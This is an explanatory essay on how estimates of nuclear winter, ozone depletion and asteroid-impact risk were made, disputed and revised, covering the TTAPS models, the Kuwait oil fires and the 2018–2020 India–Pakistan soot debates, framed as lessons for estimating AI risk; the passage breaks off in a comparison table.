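# How estimates of nuclear winter, ozone loss and asteroid impacts were revised, and what that teaches about estimating AI risk

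## How do you estimate a catastrophe that has never happened?

Between the 1970s and the 1990s, scientists made numerical estimates of three physical catastrophes that nobody had observed in full. Nuclear winter is the cooling that would follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked the sunlight. Ozone depletion is the thinning of the layer of gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. It is caused mainly by chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), long-lived industrial gases that release chlorine there. The third is the impact of an asteroid a kilometre or more across, which is large enough to disturb the global climate. In each case, researchers published an early estimate, others disputed it in public, and the estimate changed, sometimes by a factor of ten. Researchers and forecasters now publish estimates for catastrophes that artificial intelligence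 (AI) might cause or enable, and the older cases offer some evidence of how such estimates change.

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) sets out four questions that risk analysts ask about this kind of problem: what can go wrong, how likely it is, how bad the consequences would be, and over what period. Records answer most of these questions for floods or car crashes, but the only direct evidence for nuclear war, according to the report, is Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Analysts have to rely on indirect evidence for the rest, such as near misses, test flights of missiles with inert payloads, computer models, war games, and expert opinion.

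### A chain of links

Nobody can observe the whole event, but people can often study its parts. The nuclear industry turned this into a method in 1975 with the Reactor Safety Study. Its analysts broke a reactor disaster down into smaller failures, gave each a probability, and combined the results (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). A catastrophe model is a chain of such estimates, running from a triggering event to harm on a very large scale.

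*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies study that the US Congress requested, has a good diagram of a "causal pathway", which runs roughly as follows.

1. **Detonation.** Some number of warheads explode, with some mix of sizes and targets.
2. **Fire.** Heat and blast start fires. How much burns depends partly on the fuel loading, the mass of burnable material per unit of ground area.
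3. **Smoke.** The fires send up soot. In the lower atmosphere it comes down again within days or weeks; in the stratosphere, the layer above, it can stay for years. The soot injection is the mass that fires put into the upper atmosphere, in teragrams (Tg), and 1 Tg is a million tonnes.
4. **Climate.** Less sunlight reaches the ground. Land cools fast, oceans slowly, and rainfall and ozone change too.
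5. **Crops.** Plants and ecosystems respond to the cold, the dark and the ultraviolet light.
6. **Society.** Harvests, trade, markets and governments hold up or fail.

Each step in the pathway adds to the uncertainty. The committee judged knowledge of the climate link fairly robust, but knowledge of fires and of human behaviour much weaker.

There are two sorts of arithmetic in such a chain. If the question is how likely a whole sequence is, analysts multiply conditional probabilities, as the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the second phase of the 2023 study, describes. For three events,

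P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where the upright bar means "given". If the question is how much of something results, they multiply quantities. A simple version for soot is

soot injection = area burned × fuel loading × share of fuel that burns × soot per tonne burned × share of soot that reaches the upper atmosphere.

### Wrong values and missing processes

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of a quantity already in the model. For example, an analyst might set the fuel loading of a modern city 50% too high. Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model includes the right processes.

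*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) illustrates the difference with an asteroid passing the Earth. Its position, velocity and mass are parameters, which better telescopes will measure more precisely. But someone also has to decide whether the asteroid's inner structure matters and whether the calculation can leave out the other planets. More precise parameters won't correct a wrong decision about either. The paper also gives an example from weapons design. In 1954, with lives depending on their estimate, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy.

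The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides structural uncertainty into two kinds in its guidance on reactor risk, NUREG-1855 (2017). Model uncertainty arises where several approaches are available and none is clearly more correct, and completeness uncertainty arises where the model omits something that contributes to the risk. These distinctions are useful because the remedies differ. Analysts can give an uncertain parameter a probability distribution and carry it through the calculation. For a disputed modelling choice, they can run the alternatives and see whether the answer changes. A known omission calls for a separate, deliberately pessimistic calculation. For omissions nobody has thought of, the NRC relies on safety margins. It also acknowledges that parameter and model uncertainty can be hard to separate, since changing a parameter can subtly change the form of the model.

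### Estimates that begin with "if"

A conditional estimate describes what would follow if some event happened, without estimating how likely the event is. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) is a clear example. It uses existing climate simulations, with a soot injection of 5 Tg for a regional war and 150 Tg for a global one, to estimate how many more people in the United States, China and Russia would die of skin cancer. It estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of such deaths. Readers can accept that figure however likely they think such a war is.

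An unconditional estimate also needs the probability of the war. According to *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, assessments of that probability rest largely on intuition and "span the spectrum from zero to certainty". So even with a perfect conditional estimate, the expected harm could be anywhere between nothing and the full toll. Much public confusion about catastrophe figures comes from treating conditional estimates as unconditional ones.

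Ord and his co-authors argue that every calculated probability carries one more condition, which its authors seldom state: that their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. A safety report supplies P(X | A). A decision-maker wants P(X), and the two are related by

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one such report in a thousand has a serious flaw. If this report is flawed, suppose the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The chance that the report is flawed and disaster happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report.

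How seriously to take this depends on the two invented figures of one in a thousand. As some evidence for the first, Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of retractions in biomedicine. It implies that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and plenty of flawed papers are never retracted. The second figure has much less support, and they admit that nobody has much idea what it should be. If it were one in a million instead, the report's figure would only double. The correction also matters only for very small probabilities. It might raise an estimate of 10 percent to 10.001 percent. Another independent argument for safety would reduce the problem, because both arguments would have to fail.

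### Counting and judging

Researchers can estimate some probabilities by counting. They can derive the average rate of asteroid impacts from the craters on the Moon or from the asteroids now in orbits near the Earth's, as Morrison (2002) explains in *Dealing with the impact hazard*. The two methods use different data, so each is a check on the other.

Nobody can count nuclear wars in that way, so the probability of a nuclear war expresses a degree of belief, and two well-informed people can disagree about it. Estimates based on counts also depend on a judgement that the future will resemble the period of the count. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. It notes that the engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and calls the difference "one of degree".

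Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining such probabilities from specialists. The structure is needed because unaided experts are overconfident. The 2023 National Academies committee cites an experiment in which people gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2 percent of the time. Their ranges missed it 41 percent of the time, and 23 percent after a round of feedback. One remedy is to test the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well, though they may not be as accurate about an unprecedented event.

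Each detail added to a chain of events makes the story more vivid and so more believable, but it also makes the whole sequence less likely. This can lead people to overestimate the risk. People also forget routes to disaster that they cannot easily imagine, which makes their total estimate too low. There is no general rule about which bias is stronger.

### How errors compound

Suppose each of the five factors in the soot formula is uncertain by a factor of 3, meaning that its true value probably lies between a third of the best estimate and three times it. How uncertain is their product?

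If all five estimates are too low by a factor of 3, the result is too low by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243. That would take bad luck or a common cause. When the errors are independent, some run high while others run low, and they partly cancel. Logarithms show by how much, since they turn the product into a sum. For independent quantities the variances add (a variance is the square of the typical spread), so five equal spreads combine into one that is √5, or about 2.24, times as wide. Back on the ordinary scale, that is

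3^√5 ≈ 12.

The calculation assumes that each error follows a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models* (Slob, 1994) gives the formulae for this case, which are simple enough for a desk calculator. *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a shortcut. If N links are each uncertain by a factor r, their product is uncertain by a factor of r to the power √N when the errors are independent, and r to the power N when they are perfectly correlated.

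For an invented central estimate of 10 Tg, independent errors give a range from a little under 1 Tg to nearly 120 Tg. The low end is below the skin cancer study's regional-war scenario, and the high end is close to its global-war scenario. If the errors all run in the same direction, the range widens to between 0.04 Tg and more than 2,400 Tg, which is too wide to be of much use.

The combined factor for a real chain falls somewhere between 12 and 243, and is about 70 if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. Errors can be correlated because a team that prefers cautious assumptions, or alarming ones, may make them at every link. The factors can also be physically related, since a fire with more fuel may burn hotter and carry its smoke higher. In models of AI risk, Jackson and colleagues observe, most analysts assume independence even though this is "rarely justified" because an AI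 system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the next. Accounting for correlation is laborious because somebody must estimate it for every pair of parameters, and five parameters have ten pairs while ten parameters have forty-five.

All these factors measure only parameter uncertainty. They are based on the assumptions that the five factors are the right ones and that effects grow in proportion to causes. They would not reflect a missing process like the one missed before the Castle Bravo test.

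### The three cases

The first nuclear winter estimate to draw wide attention assumed that a war had occurred. Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983), in *Nuclear winter*, adapted models of volcanic eruptions to the smoke and dust of a nuclear exchange. One of the team, the astronomer Carl Sagan, described the work to the public in a magazine essay, also titled *Nuclear Winter* (1983). He reported that the group's calculations of the cooling after large eruptions, generally a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements. This comparison tested the link from particles to temperature, but it could not test assumptions about how cities burn.

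The 1974 ozone warning from the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland was conditional on the release of CFCs, which was already happening. Estimates of asteroid risk were unconditional from early on. Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993), in *The Impact Hazard*, worked out the consequences of impacts of different energies and a person's chance of dying in one. Such an average can also mislead. Chapman (2001), in *Impact lethality and risks in today's world*, put the yearly death rate near that of airliner crashes, though in almost every year impacts kill no one.

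| Case | Harm | First prominent estimate | What was uncertain | What evidence could be had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter | Cold and darkness that ruin harvests far from the war | Turco and colleagues, 1983: land temperatures as low as −15 to −25 °C after many simulated exchanges of several thousand megatons | How much smoke the fires would make, and how high it would rise | Volcanic eruptions, past city fires; no test of the whole chain |
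| Ozone loss | More ultraviolet light at the ground, with more skin cancer and damage to living things | Molina and Rowland, 1974: chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone in the stratosphere | The speed of the chemical reactions, and whether the list of them was complete | Laboratory experiments, and measurements of the ozone layer itself |
| Asteroid impact | Possibly more than a billion deaths | Morrison and colleagues, 1993: risk of death by size of impact, with virtually none below 10 megatons | How many large asteroids come near the Earth, and what a large impact would do | Craters on the Moon, telescope surveys, traces of ancient impacts |

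Like the estimates in these cases, some estimates of AI catastrophe are built as causal chains that end in an event nobody has seen. Jackson and colleagues point out that there are no outcomes to test such models against, and that people build them to prevent the events they describe.

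## Why did the first nuclear winter estimates fall?

Estimates of nuclear winter rose sharply before they fell. In 1975 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences compared the dust and smoke from a nuclear war with those from a large volcanic eruption. Scientists suspected that past eruptions had cooled the Earth by about a degree for a year or two, and the panel expected the effects of a war to lie "within normal global climatic variability", according to The Discovery of Global Warming's *Wintry Doom* (2022). By the end of 1983 the best-known estimate was a cooling of more than 30 °C. The 1975 error was structural, because the panel had concentrated on dust, while the later estimate added huge amounts of smoke from burning cities and forests.

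Paul Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric scientist, reviewed the panel's report soon after collecting smoke samples from burning forests in Brazil. He and John Birks of the University of Colorado were studying how a nuclear war would change atmospheric chemistry, which depends on sunlight, and they realized that smoke could block much of that light. In 1982 they estimated how much sunlight would be lost if a war set fire to a million square kilometres of forest, and suggested that burning cities and oil stores might produce even more smoke. Scouras, Ice and Proper point out in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) that Crutzen and Birks did not calculate the effect on temperature.

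### The 1983 calculation

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan did calculate one, in the 1983 paper known by their initials as TTAPS. Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter* credits Turco with the phrase "nuclear winter". The TTAPS baseline was a war of 5,000 megatons, of which 1,000 fell on cities and industry.

Levi and Rothman (1985) explain in *Nuclear winter: A matter of degrees* how the group estimated the amount of smoke. The calculation has the same form as the soot formula in the previous section, with a separate column for each kind of fire.

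| | Forests | City centres | Rest of cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area burned (km²) | 500,000 | 12,000 | 228,000 |
| Fuel burned (g per cm²) | 0.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Smoke per gram of fuel (g) | 0.032 | 0.023 | 0.045 |
| Share left after early rain | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Smoke (Tg) | 81 | 14 | 115 |

In the last column, 1.5 grams per square centimetre is 15,000 tonnes per square kilometre, so the fires burn about 3,400 million tonnes of fuel. They turn 4.5 percent of it into smoke, and rain soon removes a quarter of that. The three columns add up to 210 Tg, and smouldering fires brought the group's own total to 225 Tg. These figures count all the smoke, much of it low in the atmosphere. The soot injections of 5 Tg and 150 Tg mentioned earlier count only the black part of the smoke that reaches the upper atmosphere, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

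The next step was to work out how much sunlight the smoke would absorb. This depends on a quantity called the optical depth,

τ = k × m / a

where k is the absorbing area of each gram of smoke, m is the mass of smoke and a is the area it covers. The share of light from an overhead Sun that escapes absorption is e^−τ. The TTAPS group took k to be 2 square metres per gram. Spread 210 Tg evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, which covers about 255 million square kilometres, and τ comes to about 1.6. Only a fifth of the light then gets through, and less when the Sun is low and its light takes a longer path through the smoke.

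The group calculated temperatures from the lost sunlight using a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air. The model had no winds or oceans, and its smoke covered the hemisphere evenly from the start. It needed little computing time, so the group could run it for many war scenarios. In the baseline case, the land cooled by 30 to 35 °C within a few weeks and was still colder than normal a year later. Smoke caused the sharp drop, and dust from explosions at ground level prolonged the cold because fireballs carry it into the stratosphere.

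In another case, an attack of only 100 megatons, all of it on cities, produced about as much cooling as the 5,000-megaton war. People often cited this case as evidence that even a small nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter. Levi and Rothman showed that the result depended heavily on its inputs. Every bomb had to explode over a built-up centre, and the fires had to burn about a tenth of the urban area of roughly 1,000 cities, with more than 500 million inhabitants. For this case the group had also doubled the fuel loading, doubled the share of each city that counted as its centre, and more than doubled the smoke that each tonne of fuel left in the air. Together these changes raised the smoke nearly tenfold. With the baseline inputs, the same attack would have produced perhaps 15 Tg of smoke.

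Turco, Toon and colleagues called their results "necessarily imprecise", though they considered the most probable effects serious. John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, complained in 1984 that they still had not published the detailed discussion of assumptions they had promised. The early investigators also left the first one to four days out of their calculations, when rain might remove much of the smoke, because nobody could yet model thousands of separate fires and their plumes.

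Michael MacCracken in California and Vladimir Aleksandrov in Moscow got similar answers from different models at about the same time. Muench, Banta and colleagues (1988), in *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict*, a review for the US Air Force, judged that this agreement was mostly not independent confirmation. The teams had used the same or similar figures for the amount of soot, the size of its particles and how strongly it absorbs light. All of them had skipped the first few days. They had also assumed so much smoke that the ground was almost dark in every model, which made similar cooling inevitable.

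### Oceans, winds and seasons

Oceans cool slowly, so the air above them warms the land nearby. In the original paper, TTAPS estimated that this would reduce the cooling by about 30 percent in the middle of a continent and 70 percent on the coast. A drop of 35 °C becomes about 25 °C inland and 10 °C on the coast. So part of the apparent fall in later estimates is only the difference between the TTAPS figure for a planet without oceans and the group's own corrected figure.

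Researchers next improved the estimates by using three-dimensional models, which divide the globe into boxes and calculate the winds between them. In 1984 Curt Covey, Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson of the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado placed a fixed belt of dense smoke around the northern mid-latitudes in one of these models and simulated three different seasons. Averaged over land between 30 and 60 degrees north, the cooling after 10 to 15 days was about 25 °C in July, 18 °C in April and only 4 °C in January. The TTAPS model had used average conditions for the whole year, so it could not show that a war in winter would cool the land far less than one in summer. The July figure, though, was about the same as the inland TTAPS figure after the ocean correction.

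Real smoke would also be patchy at first. MacCracken's group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory simulated smoke released at a few separate points and found July cooling of 30 to 35 °C beneath it, while large areas of the globe were hardly affected. After about a month, the patches merged into a nearly even layer. When the group used a tenth as much smoke, only a few spots cooled, and only by a few degrees.

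### Rain removes smoke, but sunlight lifts it

In 1985 Thompson simulated winds carrying the smoke, and a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory also simulated rain washing it out. Muench and colleagues compared the two sets of July results for land between 30 and 60 degrees north, reading some of the values off charts.

| Smoke released | NCAR, no removal by rain | Los Alamos, with removal by rain |
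|---|---|---|
| 60 Tg | 14 °C | 10 °C |
| 170 to 180 Tg | 23 °C | 20 °C |
| 500 to 540 Tg | 26 °C | 30 °C |

Rain reduced the cooling in the first two rows but not in the third. However, the teams averaged over different days and started their smoke at slightly different heights, so rain is not the only reason the columns differ.

The first column also shows that cooling is not proportional to smoke. Tripling the baseline amount adds only 3 °C of cooling, because the baseline already blocks nearly all the light, though the extra smoke does make the darkness last longer. A third of the baseline amount gives 9 °C less cooling. The early teams' temperatures would therefore have been much further off if they had overestimated the smoke by a factor of three than if they had underestimated it by the same factor.

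The Los Alamos team also found an effect that worked against the other corrections. Black smoke absorbs sunlight, heats the surrounding air and rises with it. In the July simulation with 170 Tg of smoke, air about 15 km above the Arctic warmed by about 100 °C. This hot layer lay above the weather and stopped clouds from forming within it, so rain could not reach the smoke there. After three weeks, about ten times as much smoke remained as in a run where the smoke did not absorb sunlight. In the January simulations, the ratio was about three.

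After 40 days, 36 percent of the July smoke was still in the air, compared with 14 percent of the January smoke. Only 7 percent remained from a July injection of 5 Tg, which was too small to heat the air much. So for a large summer war, the new models predicted less severe cold at first, but they also suggested it would last longer.

Several smaller corrections followed. Smoke traps some of the heat that the ground radiates, as a greenhouse gas does. The physicist Fred Singer had raised this objection in 1984 and suggested that the surface might even warm, but the TTAPS team had replied that the effect was too small to matter. When NCAR scientists included this effect in their models, it reduced the cooling by about 6 or 7 °C. Singer was right about the direction, but the correction was much too small to turn the cooling into warming. In one of the same studies, adding a layer of dust increased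 the cooling by 8 °C, so the two omissions had roughly cancelled out.

The height of the smoke also affected the estimated cooling. Levi and Rothman cite a one-dimensional study in which the surface cooled by 32 °C when the smoke was equally dense from the ground to 10 km, but by only 22 °C when most of it was lower down. More intense fires send smoke higher. In simulations with the heat of a firestorm, it reached 8 to 10 km, but when the modellers cut the heat to about 15 percent of that, almost all of it stayed below 4 km. Muench and colleagues thought the weaker fires were more typical of a modern city.

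Estimates of how much forest would burn also fell. A 1985 study by Small and Bush found that attacks on rural targets would burn 10 to 100 times less fuel than earlier work had assumed, though a later analysis raised their figure about tenfold. Turco (1986), in *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, argued that this made little difference to the theory because most of the effect came from cities and industry. Forests had supplied more than a third of the smoke in the 1983 baseline, but only about 10 percent of forest smoke is black carbon, which supports Turco's point.

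### How far the estimates fell

The National Research Council, the Academy's research arm, used a baseline of 180 Tg of smoke in its 1985 assessment but considered anything from 20 to 650 Tg plausible. Levi and Rothman combined their ranges for each factor and got 4 to 318 Tg. In the simulations above, the low end of either range would produce little cooling and the high end would produce catastrophic cooling. The uncertainty about smoke therefore affected the estimated cooling more than all the temperature corrections combined, and better climate models could not reduce that uncertainty.

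In the international review that followed, the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE) expected 50 to 150 Tg of smoke to remain after early rain, including about 30 Tg of black carbon. For a war between spring and early autumn, it estimated that land under dense patches of smoke could cool by 20 to 40 °C within a few days. This range describes the worst-affected places for a short time, whereas the TTAPS estimate was an average. Across the northern mid-latitudes, SCOPE expected summer temperatures to drop to those of autumn or early winter for weeks. After a winter war, conditions in many areas might be no worse than a severe winter. SCOPE assumed that rain would remove 30 to 50 percent of the smoke on the first day, and called this assumption a major uncertainty in every assessment to date.

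Turco argued in 1986 that the new cooling figures were very similar to those of 1983 "when proper comparisons are made". He was defending his own paper, but the figures up to that point support his claim. The 1983 estimate, adjusted for the effect of the oceans, was about 25 °C of cooling inland, and the three-dimensional models had given 20 to 25 °C for July.

The estimate fell clearly below that only in the summer of 1986, when *Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986) reported much less cooling for the same amount of smoke. Their model now included rain, dust, trapped heat and the clumping of particles. The paper appeared in *Foreign Affairs*, where Sagan (1983) had argued for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, and the next issue carried several replies.

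Sagan objected that Thompson and Schneider had plotted the TTAPS temperature curve without its ocean correction, and that their smoke started too low and washed out too soon. They answered that the difference would be large even with the correction. Turco did not dispute their results, but pointed out that a summer cooling of only 5 to 10 °C would still severely damage agriculture. Two other correspondents, Rathjens and Siegel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that even the milder phrase "nuclear fall" might be an overstatement. Thompson and Schneider disagreed, warning that a cooling of 3.5 °C in the subtropics, which sounds harmless, might disrupt the monsoon and cause mass starvation.

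*Climate and Smoke*, the TTAPS team's own 1990 reappraisal, estimated that northern mid-latitude land would cool by an average of 10 to 20 °C in midsummer, and by up to 35 °C in some places, for the amounts of soot judged most likely in a full-scale war. The average is between a third and two-thirds of the original baseline figure, and somewhat closer to it once oceans are taken into account. The harm did not shrink in proportion, because crops fail well before summer temperatures reach freezing.

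### The Kuwait oil fires

Researchers rarely had a chance to test their assumptions about fires and smoke. In August 1985 foresters in Ontario burned 6.4 square kilometres of flattened timber, and Turco went to watch. The smoke rose to about 6 km and formed a cloud, but no rain appeared. No aircraft was available to take samples, so nobody could measure how the cloud had changed the smoke. Peter Hobbs of the University of Washington had tried and failed that summer to get money for research flights over forest fires.

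A much larger test came in 1991. In January, as Iraq threatened to destroy Kuwait's oil wells, several of the scientists behind the nuclear winter papers, including Sagan, Turco and Crutzen, warned in the press that the smoke could cool large regions. Sagan said on American television that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. Singer, on the same programme, predicted that it would stay low and that rain would remove it within days. Iraqi troops then set fire to more than 600 wells, the last of which burned until November. While the fires were burning, modellers at the UK Meteorological Office calculated that days would be about 10 °C colder within roughly 200 km of the wells, but that any change in the Asian monsoon would be within its normal year-to-year variation.

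This time Hobbs had his aircraft, and he and Lawrence Radke flew through the smoke that spring. They published their measurements in *Science* in 1992. Over parts of the Persian Gulf the smoke absorbed 75 to 80 percent of the sunlight, but they concluded that it probably had no significant effect on the global climate. The fires emitted fewer particles than expected, and the smoke was less black. It mostly stayed below about 6 km, well short of the stratosphere, and did not stay in the air long. Sagan later acknowledged that his forecast had been wrong. Temperatures had dropped by 4 to 6 °C over the Gulf, but the effects he had predicted for Asia had not occurred.

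The measurements refuted the forecast that a few hundred burning wells would cool much of a continent. They were also evidence against assuming that a large mass of dark smoke will always heat itself and rise into the stratosphere. They are weaker evidence about burning cities, for three reasons.

The Kuwait oil fires produced far less soot than the SCOPE estimate assumed. Hobbs and Radke measured about 3,400 tonnes a day, and at that rate the wells would have needed some 24 years to produce SCOPE's 30 Tg of black carbon. Self-heating depends on the amount of smoke, and in the earlier Los Alamos simulations, small injections washed out quickly.

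Each burning well in Kuwait was also a separate flame, often with open desert around it, whereas in a firestorm the fires across a whole district feed one column of rising air. The air over Kuwait was also dry. Muench and colleagues describe a simulated city fire that lifted smoke into the stratosphere in moist air. Most of the energy came from water vapour condensing in the cloud above the fire, and when the modellers removed the moisture, nearly all the smoke stayed in the lower atmosphere. That result would lead us to expect the low plume seen over Kuwait.

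The finding about soot is harder to dismiss, because the 1980s estimates were based on oil making especially black smoke. But oil that sprays from a well under pressure mixes with plenty of air, which makes the smoke paler. A refinery or a block of flats might burn differently. By then the Cold War was ending and research on nuclear winter had almost stopped, so nobody followed the Kuwait flights with similar measurements of a large city fire.

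## Why do nuclear winter models still disagree?

Research on nuclear winter revived in 2007 with studies of a much smaller war. Brian Toon and Richard Turco, two members of the TTAPS group, joined Alan Robock of Rutgers University and others to study what would happen if India and Pakistan, which had both tested nuclear weapons by then, each exploded 50 bombs over the other's cities. Each bomb would have a yield of 15 kilotons, about the same as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The total was 1.5 megatons, compared with 5,000 megatons in the 1983 baseline, but the group concluded that the smoke could still cool the whole planet for years. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the same war and found no nuclear winter.

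### Estimating the soot

Toon, Turco and colleagues (2007), in *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts*, applied the soot formula given earlier to each of the 100 fires. They took the burned area from Hiroshima, where the fire covered 13 km². They found very little data on burnable material in Indian or Pakistani cities, so they estimated it from population. Dividing all the wood, plastic, oil and asphalt in the developed world around 1980 by the number of people there gave about 11 tonnes each. They multiplied this by the number of people living in the most crowded districts, where they assumed the bombs would fall. The average fuel loading came to 35 grams per square centimetre in India and 28 in Pakistan, or 350,000 and 280,000 tonnes per square kilometre. They assumed that all of it burned, that each tonne made 20 kg of soot, and that early rain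 removed a fifth of the soot. For the attack on India, this gives

50 fires × 13 km² × 350,000 tonnes per km² × 1 (share burned) × 0.02 (soot per tonne) × 0.8 (share left after rain) ≈ 3.6 million tonnes, or 3.6 Tg.

The attack on Pakistan adds 2.9 Tg. The group's total was 6.6 Tg, but most climate modellers have since used 5 Tg for this war.

Toon and his co-authors acknowledged that two of these inputs, complete burning and little removal by rain, were upper limits. They also estimated that people in developing countries might have only a third to a half as much burnable material as people in rich ones, but left this out of the calculation. Including it would lower the total to between 2.2 and 3.3 Tg. Their method can also underestimate the burnable material. It gives 12 grams per square centimetre for the most crowded parts of American cities, while an earlier study estimated 63 grams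 for the centres of the densest ones.

The group found that small bombs produce about 100 times as much smoke per kiloton as large ones, because a large bomb burns a wide area that includes thinly built suburbs. This explains how such a small war could matter. It also makes the result depend on the choice of targets, which the group said was probably its largest source of uncertainty.

### A thin layer that lasts for years

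If 5 Tg of soot spread evenly around the globe, its optical depth would be about 0.07, and it would absorb about 7 percent of the light from an overhead Sun, compared with about four-fifths for the TTAPS smoke. Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007), in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, still estimated serious effects because the soot stayed up for so long. They placed it in the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere, and sunlight heated it and lifted it much higher. According to Scouras and colleagues, land in the simulation cooled by 1 to 2 °C for several years and precipitation fell by about 10 percent.

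Los Alamos scientists had found the same lifting effect in the 1980s, but the models of that time did not extend high enough to follow it. In *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, Toon, Robock and Turco (2008) reported that soot in newer models rose well above the top of the older ones and took about five years to fall to 37 percent of its initial mass. Researchers in the 1980s had assumed one year, which would leave less than 1 percent after five years.

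Mills and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, used a more complete model, with a moving ocean, sea ice and ozone chemistry. In their simulations, the soot took 8.7 years to fall to 37 percent of its initial amount. The global average surface temperature dropped by 1.1 °C in the first year and by 1.6 °C after five. The heated stratosphere also lost 20 to 50 percent of its ozone over populated areas.

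Other climate models give broadly similar answers when they start with similar soot. Stenke and colleagues (2013), in *Climate and chemistry effects of a regional scale nuclear conflict*, used a model from a different family and tried soot injections from 1 to 12 Tg because they considered the fuel and targets so uncertain. Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia*, put 150 Tg of soot into two models, and the globe cooled by more than 8 °C in both. This agreement is good evidence about the climate link in the chain but, as in 1983, not about the earlier links, because the teams had all assumed that the soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

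### The Los Alamos result

Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated the fires and their plumes instead of assuming a height for the soot. To check their climate model, they first placed 5 Tg of soot between about 9 and 13 km, and the effects were similar to those in earlier studies. They then used the soot from their simulated fires. These fires produced about 3.7 Tg, not much less than 5 Tg, but the vast majority of it stayed below about 12 km, where the weather soon removed it. None of these simulations produced a nuclear winter. The remaining effects on temperature were small, lasted no more than five years and were concentrated in the far north.

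Reisner's group had simulated the same war as Mills's, with the same climate model. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow a nuclear explosion. Together with the 5 Tg check, the shared scenario and model leave little doubt about this.

In a 2019 comment, Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen argued that Los Alamos had simulated the wrong kind of fire in the wrong kind of place. The model city was a suburban part of Atlanta, near a country club. Its fuel loading averaged 0.91 grams per square centimetre across the simulated area, and they estimated that it was only 0.14 in the target area. They also objected that the winds were too strong for a firestorm, that the simulation covered only 40 minutes, and that the air was dry, which left out the extra lift from condensing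 water vapour.

The Los Alamos team answered each point in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019). They said the wind near the ground was only 2.4 metres per second, below the maximum for a firestorm. They said the short simulation was long enough because most of the soot that can reach the upper atmosphere does so early. They also ran new simulations with far more fuel, up to about 73 grams per square centimetre, and still found little extra soot at high altitude. They agreed that their original fire had not become a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani city centres, where most buildings are concrete. They also agreed that the heat released by clouds needed more research.

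That last concession weakens their reply on fuel. In the 1980s simulation of a city fire described earlier, the smoke reached the stratosphere only in moist air. If dry air kept the Los Alamos smoke low, adding fuel would not show how high smoke would rise in a humid South Asian summer.

Real firestorms don't clearly support either side. Toon's 2007 paper cites an estimate that the cloud over Hamburg in 1943 reached about 9 km, only the bottom of the layer where the Rutgers group placed all its soot. Later simulations of the Hamburg fire put the peak at 12 km and the smoke downwind at 8 km. Toon's paper calculates that the five great city fires of the Second World War might together have put 5 percent as much smoke into the stratosphere as the India–Pakistan war would, too little for the instruments of the 1940s to detect.

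### What changes when there is more fuel?

A third team, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, published *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020). Livermore, like Los Alamos, designs American nuclear weapons, so the disagreement is not simply between weapons scientists and their critics. The team simulated the smoke plumes with a weather model and passed the results to a global climate model. They released 5 Tg of soot in the simulations and varied the fuel loading and the weather.

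In Livermore's simulations, when the fires burned 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, the soot stayed low and soon washed out, with no effect on the global climate. When they burned 16 grams, as in historical firestorms, the soot rose high enough for sunlight to lift it into the stratosphere. ZME Science reported that this would cool the globe by about 1 to 1.5 °C. Scouras and colleagues note that the cooling ended sooner than in Mills's simulations. Livermore's result is therefore close to Los Alamos's for a suburb and much closer to the Rutgers group's for a dense city.

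The table compares the values that the three teams used, all for 100 explosions of 15 kilotons.

| Link | Toon and colleagues, 2007 | Los Alamos, 2018 | Livermore, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel loading (g per cm²) | 35 in India, 28 in Pakistan | 0.91 on average | 1 to 16 burned |
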